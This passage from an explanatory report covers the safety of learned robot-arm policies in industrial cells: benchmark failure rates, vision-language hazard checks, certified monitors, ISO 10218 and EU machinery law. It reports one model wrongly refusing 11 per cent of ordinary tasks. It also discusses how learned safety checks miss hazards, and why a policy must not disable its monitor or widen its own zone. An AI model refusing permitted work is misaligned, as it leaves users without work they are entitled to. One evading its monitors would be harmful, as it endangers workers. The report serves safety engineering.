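| Collision with an obstacle or the target object | Kim, Lee and colleagues | 8% | Force limit if the contact is hard; zone limit if the obstacle is fixed |
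| Object moved before the robot has dealt with what rests on it or in it | Luo and colleagues | 92% | None |
| Unsafe contact or route during the motion | Luo and colleagues | 68% | Zone limit for fixed objects; force limit for hard contacts |
| Unstable or badly placed object at the end | Luo and colleagues | 52% | None |

The percentages for *SafeVLA-Bench* cover only runs where the limit in question applied, and those for *SafeStage* cover only tasks with that type of hazard.

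A speed limit alone would not have reliably caught any of these failures. A force limit is best suited to catching excessive contact, but half of the tabletop violations stayed above 200 N for no longer than one control step, or 50 ms. In those cases, an arm that takes 100 ms to react would start braking after the peak had passed. In the kitchen, the typical violation lasted up to 200 ms, so a stop could at least have shortened it.

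A monitor that enforced all of Fan and colleagues' limits would also have blocked useful work. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every policy broke at least one limit.

Simulated household tasks are weak evidence about factories. A production cell usually contains few kinds of parts, in known places, and its developers can train the policy for one task. Fan and colleagues' scenes contained no people, and most of the violations in the table would damage objects rather than injure anyone. The simulator also smooths out brief impacts, so its peak forces are unreliable. In a small trial on a real arm, Fan and colleagues found that 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe. The problem therefore exists outside simulation, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 34 per cent.

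The types of failure are more likely to carry over to factories than their frequencies. A policy that pulls out the bottom box of a stack makes the same mistake in a warehouse as in a kitchen.

### Turning hazards into forbidden regions

One remedy is to have a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, identify dangerous pairs of objects, and to have the software keep the arm out of the places where they would meet. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' system works in four steps:

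1. The model receives a camera image and the instruction. It refuses tasks that cannot be done safely, such as heating a metal cup in a microwave.
2. For other tasks, it names each hazard as a pair of objects and a relation to avoid, for example "cup", "laptop" and "above".
3. The software locates both objects with a depth camera. It extends the laptop's shape upwards into a pillar and treats that space as an obstacle for the cup.
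4. An obstacle-avoidance program steers the cup around the pillar.

In simulation, the system moved a cup next to a laptop safely in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 10 per cent for ordinary obstacle avoidance. On a real arm, it succeeded in all five runs, while ordinary obstacle avoidance succeeded in one of five. When the robot carried a dripping raw steak, the system succeeded safely in four of five real runs, compared with one of five for ordinary obstacle avoidance.

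The error rate depends on the model and on whether it must choose from a fixed set of safety functions. When it had to, GPT-6 missed 4 per cent of the hazards, Claude Fable 5.1 missed 11 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 60 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed less than 1 per cent when prompted without the functions, but wrongly refused 11 per cent of tasks. With the functions, it refused fewer than 1 per cent of tasks but missed 24 per cent of the hazards. The system also takes only one image, at the start, so it creates no region for a phone that someone puts down later.

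Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, treat risk as a cost that the planner weighs against path length. A language model rates how risky it is to hold one object on each of six sides of another. The software lowers the risk where something, such as a shelf above a laptop, lies between the two objects.

In a simulated test with a cup of water and a laptop, this method lengthened the path from 0.68 to 0.91 m and lowered the highest risk along it from 0.999 to 0.691, on a scale from 0 to 1 that people had defined for the test. The cup still passed through part of the risky region, which a hard limit would have prevented.

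Lee, Guo and Kavraki also compared three language models' judgments of 30 object pairs with human ratings. The models agreed with people on whether a pair was risky for 27, 28 and 29 of the pairs. All three misjudged one of the pairs, so a backup model would not have caught that error.

### Checking an action before the robot carries it out

LEASH, a system by Zhu and colleagues, checks decisions instead of drawing regions. It runs one check on the instruction before the robot starts, one on each proposed action, and one when the gripper is about to open or pour. For each check, a fast AI model uses the current camera images to give a safety score between 0 and 1, and the software blocks anything at or below a threshold. The planner and the checks share 13 written rules.

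The table shows how often four AI models caused harm, or came close to it, in 276 simulated runs each. Carrying a drink over a laptop counted as harm even if nothing spilled.

| Model controlling the robot | Without LEASH | With LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% |

Even if the runs were independent, the zero for GPT-6 Astra would show only that, with 95 per cent confidence, the rate is below 1.1 per cent per run. The comparison also mixes the effect of the checks with that of the rules, because the planners in the left-hand column received no rules. One rule forbids carrying open containers of liquid over moisture-sensitive objects, which is exactly the hazard in several of the tests. A factory's hazards may not match a rule so closely.

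In simulation, the instruction check blocked only about half of the unsafe instructions, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest. Weaker planners depended more on the checks. When GPT-6 Luna controlled the robot, at least 25 unsafe actions passed the action check.

Each check takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds, during which a cup moving at 0.25 m/s travels roughly 0.4 to 0.5 m. The checks can be used to review a plan in advance, but they are too slow to monitor the motion as it happens. During a long movement, LEASH checks only gripper opening and pouring, so it can miss a hazard that appears on the way.

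Recognizing a hazard does not ensure a safe response either. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on simulated tasks. When a robot had to cut fruit near a person, GPT-4o mini identified the danger to the person in all 100 runs but never asked for help, and every run ended unsafely. In another task, it had to move a power strip before watering a plant. In 52 of 100 runs, its first plan put the strip down somewhere else without picking it up.

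Models also make errors when they judge a recording afterwards. In *SafeCasa*'s test on policy runs, the most accurate model was one its developers had trained for this purpose. Its scores correspond to wrongly flagging 22 of 166 safe runs and missing 41 of 83 unsafe ones, even though the test images for the unsafe runs were centred on the moment the event began.

Developers can also use such labels to improve the policy. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones from the same starting scene. On one set of tabletop tasks, this raised the share of safe runs from 85 to 91 per cent.

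### Learned checks and the monitor's certificate

Running a learned check alongside a certified monitor does not certify the learned check. The learned check can make mistakes even when all its hardware works, and how often it does depends on the scenes it encounters.

Suppose a policy would carry liquid over electronics once a day, and a check misses 3.8 per cent of such hazards, which was GPT-6's rate in Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' comparison. The check would miss one every 26 days on average, about 1,600 times as often as the PL d limit allows for dangerous failures. The misses would probably also cluster, because a model that misses the hazard in one arrangement of objects is likely to miss it again the next day.

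One reply is that a learned check, like the uncertified software that helps an arm avoid collisions, needs no certificate if it only reduces the risk that remains after the certified limits. A check that prevents half of the remaining accidents is worth having.

As with that software, the reply holds only if the remaining risk is acceptable without the check and nobody relies on the check, for instance by leaving equipment on the bench because the robot usually avoids it. Blocking an action also must not create a new hazard. If the check stops an arm from releasing a cup, the arm could be left holding it above the circuit board.

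### Narrowing the task, the objects and the tools

An integrator can avoid much of this uncertainty by limiting what the policy handles. Reducing the kinds of object from ten to three cuts the combinations from 450 to 30, few enough for a person to review one by one. In Kim, Nguyen and colleagues' soldering workstation, for example, the learned policies handle only known parts and tools.

Physical measures are more dependable than instructions, since safety reminders barely helped in *SafeStage*. A lid on the cup and a waterproof cover over the circuit board work whatever the policy does. A feeder that presents one part at a time keeps the policy from choosing the wrong one, and a gripper shaped for that part may be unable to pick up a knife. The integrator can also replace free-form instructions with a short menu of tested tasks, and keep displayed text out of the camera's view if the policy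 can read it.

Some of these restrictions need their own safeguards. If the assessment is valid only while the bench holds nothing but motors and cables, someone has to keep other things off it, for example with a fence that stops workers from putting them within the arm's reach. A new part or tool then requires a new assessment, even if the policy could handle it without retraining. The factory gives up some of the flexibility that makes a general policy attractive, and for a task that never changes, a taught program may be simpler.

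## What do machinery standards and law require?

An integrator must show that a robot cell is safe whether it runs a taught program or a learned policy. Most integrators base their case on ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, which was revised in 2025. Companies that sell or build cells in the European Union must also comply with machinery law, and a new regulation applies there from 20 January 2027. Neither the standard nor the regulation appears to forbid learned policies, but both require evidence that the monitor's certificate does not provide.

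### Manufacturer, integrator and user

Part 1 of the standard is for robot manufacturers. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), the British edition, treats the robot as an incomplete machine because it cannot do a specific job until someone adds a tool and a program. Part 2 covers the finished application and the cell around it. Roberta Nelson Shea (2025) explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* that an application includes the tool, the intended use, the workpieces and the task program. A learned policy that serves as the task program is therefore part of the application, and the integrator has to account for it even if another company trained it.

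A factory that buys a robot and assembles the cell itself takes on the integrator's duties. Nelson Shea, who handles technical compliance at Universal Robots, warns that many such factories think Part 2 does not apply to them. European law likewise treats a company that builds a machine for its own use as its manufacturer.

The American edition, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, follows both ISO parts. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, it also has a third part on safe operation and risk assessment for companies that use robot cells.

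The older edition of ISO 10218 is being phased out. By March 2027, European standards bodies must withdraw national standards that conflict with the new edition, and Nelson Shea expects that every robot manufacturer will need to make changes to comply by then.

### Which limits a robot needs

According to Nelson Shea, Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011. It has clauses on speed limits, monitored standstill, stopping time and stopping distance. It also covers confining the arm with mechanical stops, electromechanical switches, software limits or limits that change during operation.

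A standard can have a clause on a safety function without requiring that function in every robot cell. For example, for work close to people, BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) allows the robot, a separate protective device or both to provide the protection. The integrator chooses based on the risk assessment, and a strong fence can make a zone limit unnecessary.

Once the integrator relies on a safety function, Part 2 sets binding requirements for its performance, and the integrator has to validate its settings. The rule for calculating separation distances is also binding, but the limits for contact with people are guidance in an informative annex. Part 2 also covers tool and payload settings, which can cause monitoring errors if they are wrong.

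### The intended task and foreseeable misuse

Part 2 covers hazards that arise when people use the robot as intended or misuse it in ways the integrator could reasonably foresee. It does not list every significant hazard because applications vary too much. BSI gives the example of a small hot bolt, which can be more harmful to handle than a large box of paper tissues. The installed programs also affect the risk.

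The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, defines foreseeable misuse as unintended use that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". A worker who leaves a phone on the bench or gives the robot an untested instruction fits this description. If a policy picks up the wrong part during normal work, nobody has misused the machine. That mistake falls under a separate rule that errors in the logic of the control system must not lead to hazardous situations. An integrator can comply by preventing the error or by making sure that it cannot hurt anyone.

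The exclusions in ISO 10218 concern uses such as medicine, military work and consumer products. They do not depend on how developers produced the software, so a learned policy appears acceptable as a task program. But the integrator needs more evidence than for a taught path:

- stopping tests that cover the whole envelope
- a list of the parts, tools and instructions that the policy may handle, with the hazards of each
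- an assessment of every place where the arm could trap or strike someone, unless a guard keeps people away
- a record of which version of the policy the integrator tested

### The Machinery Regulation

The older Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, applies until 20 January 2027. Dealers may keep selling machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the Directive before that date. A Northern Ireland Assembly document on the latest amendment, from July 2026, also gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date for the Regulation.

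Manufacturers usually show compliance by following a harmonised standard. Once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Each part of ISO 10218 has a table linking its clauses to the Directive's requirements. The tables don't include the Regulation's new requirements for self-evolving machines, so an integrator needs separate evidence for those.

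These requirements apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- The control system must not cause the machine to perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space".
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays inherently safe.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep the data for a year.
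- The risk assessment must include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour.
- Where relevant, the machine must tell operators what it is going to do and why. A policy that computes only the next second of movement can announce its task but not its path.

Another rule, for all machines, forbids the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard. A policy therefore may not widen its own zone, and an operator may not raise a speed limit to avoid needless stops if the arm could then overrun into a walkway.

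### Whether a fixed policy is self-evolving

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the term covers much more than many technologists would assume.

"Evolving" ordinarily suggests that the machine changes after it goes into service. The references to a learning phase and to intended evolution support this reading, and a policy with fixed weights neither learns nor evolves in the factory. The FAA makes this distinction between learned and learning systems, but the Regulation does not.

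A fixed policy could still fall under these rules. The Regulation includes behaviour that is only partially self-evolving, and a policy that its supplier retrains every week does change in service. An authority might also decide that the rules are aimed at any behaviour that comes from training data rather than written instructions.

Assuming that the rules apply is prudent until an authority settles the question. This adds little work for a policy under a certified monitor, because the integrator already has to define the task and the movement space for the risk assessment.

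### The task and the movement space

A zone limit can enforce where a robot moves but not which task it performs. For example, a robot that picks up a knife instead of a bottle may never come near a zone boundary.

The safer reading of "task and movement space" treats the task as a separate requirement, because the Regulation restricts the machine's actions and a robot can perform the wrong action even within its permitted zone. The phrase could also mean a single space in which the robot works, in which case a zone limit would satisfy the whole requirement.

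The manufacturer decides how broadly to define the task. If the task is "handle any object on the bench", the robot can hardly go outside it, but the risk assessment has to cover everything that someone might leave there. "Place motor housings in a tray" is much easier to assess, but then something has to keep the policy within that task, such as a feeder that supplies only housings.

### Safety components that use machine learning

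The Regulation has stricter rules for machine learning that performs a safety function, such as a neural network that detects people and stops the robot. Part A of Annex I lists self-evolving safety components of this kind, which a notified body must assess. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has approved for this work. Uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology is one possible reason for listing a product in Part A. If the manufacturer builds the learned system into a machine and does not sell it separately, the assessment covers only that system.

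The meaning of "self-evolving" matters more for a person detector than for the policy. If a fixed network does not count as self-evolving, the detector would fall under Part B of the annex, with other devices that detect people, and would follow a different procedure.

A policy that only determines how the robot moves is in neither part. But the Regulation defines a safety function by its purpose of eliminating or reducing a risk. If an integrator leaves out a guard because the policy usually avoids people, or because a learned check usually blocks dangerous actions, that software now has a safety function.

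*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, affects machinery. In future, only the Machinery Regulation will contain the requirements for high-risk AI in machines. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, notes that this change was long contentious. The European Commission still has to write the requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

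The amendment also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or efficiency, unless the AI's failure would endanger health and safety. Whether this exception applies to a learned policy could depend on the hazards that remain within the monitor's limits, such as carrying an open cup over live electronics. A safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs an outside assessment. Annex I does not list ordinary robot arms, so a policy that runs one would probably not be high-risk under the present rules.

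### Supervised AI and AI that performs a safety function

The main international guidance on this distinction is the technical report TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024), which describes three uses of AI. AI can be part of a safety function, it can control equipment while a conventional safety function protects people from that equipment, or it can be used to design safety functions. The first two uses matter for robots.

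The report classifies AI by how it is used and by how well existing safety standards fit the technology. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) explains both scales. Usage levels run from A1, for AI that makes automatic decisions within a safety system, to D, for AI that has no effect on the safety function. Technology classes run from I, where existing standards are enough to develop and review the AI, to III, where they are not.

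| | Learned policy under a certified monitor | Neural network that detects people and stops the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI | A conventional safety function supervises it | It performs the safety function |
| Likely usage level | D, if the separation and the control of its behaviour are sufficient | A1 |
| Evidence | Existing standards cover the monitor | Depends on the technology class; existing standards may not be enough |

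Flehmig and colleagues chose level D for software that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels. The software advises the operators, and an independent conventional system shuts down the refuelling if the gas reaches a dangerous concentration. A robot policy has a more direct effect because it moves the arm. It can still qualify for level D if it cannot interfere with the monitor, but level D does not make its choices safe.

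ISO/IEC also describes supervision with constraints, in which one function keeps another within safe limits, as a safety-rated monitor does. According to the report, continued learning undermines earlier tests because the behaviour gradually moves away from what the developers tested. Some functional safety standards forbid AI in the safety systems they cover.

TR 5469 is only guidance, but its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will contain requirements. DIN, the German standards body, says in a project summary that the first part will cover conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. BSI reports no change of scope from the original document. The third part will give examples. The comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, a project page from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). In October, Flehmig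 and colleagues still described TS 22440 as under development.

### Legged robots

Manufacturers of legged robots have no finished standard to follow while ISO 25785-1 remains a committee draft, but they must still comply with the law. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over, with an anchorage if their shape does not make them stable. A power failure must not create a hazardous situation. A humanoid that falls when it loses power can hardly meet these rules by design alone, so it would need a barrier or an overhead support. If current technology cannot meet all the Regulation's objectives, the manufacturer must come as close to them as possible.

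### A model safety argument

Suppose an arm on a fixed base takes motor housings of up to 2 kg from a feeder and places them in a tray. A learned policy controls the arm from a separate computer. A fence closes three sides of the cell, and a light curtain guards the fourth.

The monitor limits the tool to 1 m/s and triggers a stop at the zone boundary. In the worst permitted case, the arm needs 0.5 s and 0.35 m to stop, including the reaction time. The integrator therefore sets the boundary 0.35 m inside the edge of the area the arm must not leave. A person walks 0.8 m in 0.5 s, so the light curtain has to be at least 0.8 m outside the area, plus an allowance for how far a hand can reach through the beams before they detect it.

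The overall claim is that the robot injures nobody during production. It rests on eight smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Does the monitor's certificate support it? | What to do after a policy update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects a limit violation and commands a stop | Certificate to PL d | Yes | Nothing |
| The limits, tool length and payload are correct | Measurements and validation in the cell | No | Confirm that the settings have not changed and still fit the parts |
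| The arm stops within 0.35 m | Stopping tests with the heaviest part and the arm stretched out | Partly: it covers the stop command but not the distance | Nothing, unless the payload, tool or limits change |
| The policy cannot disable or delay the monitor | Certificate, and a review of the cell's wiring and network | Partly: it covers the monitor but not the connections in the cell | Review any new connection or signal |
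| Nobody is within reach while the arm moves | Fence, certified light curtain, distance calculation and manual reset | No | Nothing, unless the layout changes |
| The gripper holds the part during a stop | Drop tests with the power off and during hard braking | No | Repeat if the policy grips the part differently |
| A part that falls or flies off stays in the cell | Calculation, and a low barrier below the curtain | No | Repeat if the parts or the release height change |
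| The robot keeps to its task | Feeder, list of permitted objects and test runs | No | Repeat the test runs |

If the gripper releases a housing 1.2 m above the floor while moving at 1 m/s, the housing lands about 0.5 m away, inside the curtain, and the low barrier stops it from rolling out.

The last claim has the weakest evidence. If the policy makes no serious mistakes in 300 test movements, the integrator can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate of serious mistakes is below 1 per cent. At 1,270 movements a shift, that could still be almost 13 mistakes. In this cell they would damage housings rather than injure people, because the fence, the curtain and the barrier protect people whichever object the policy picks up. If people worked at the bench without these safeguards, the same mistakes could injure them, and 300 trials would be far too few.

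The Machinery Regulation also requires the machine to record changes to its software and configuration, which helps show which version of the policy was running. Only an update that the manufacturer did not plan for in the original assessment can count as a substantial modification. It does if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and if addressing this takes a new guard or protective device that requires changes to the safety controls. For example, an update that enables the policy to use a heat gun might mean that the cell needs an extra interlock. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the part of the machine it affects.
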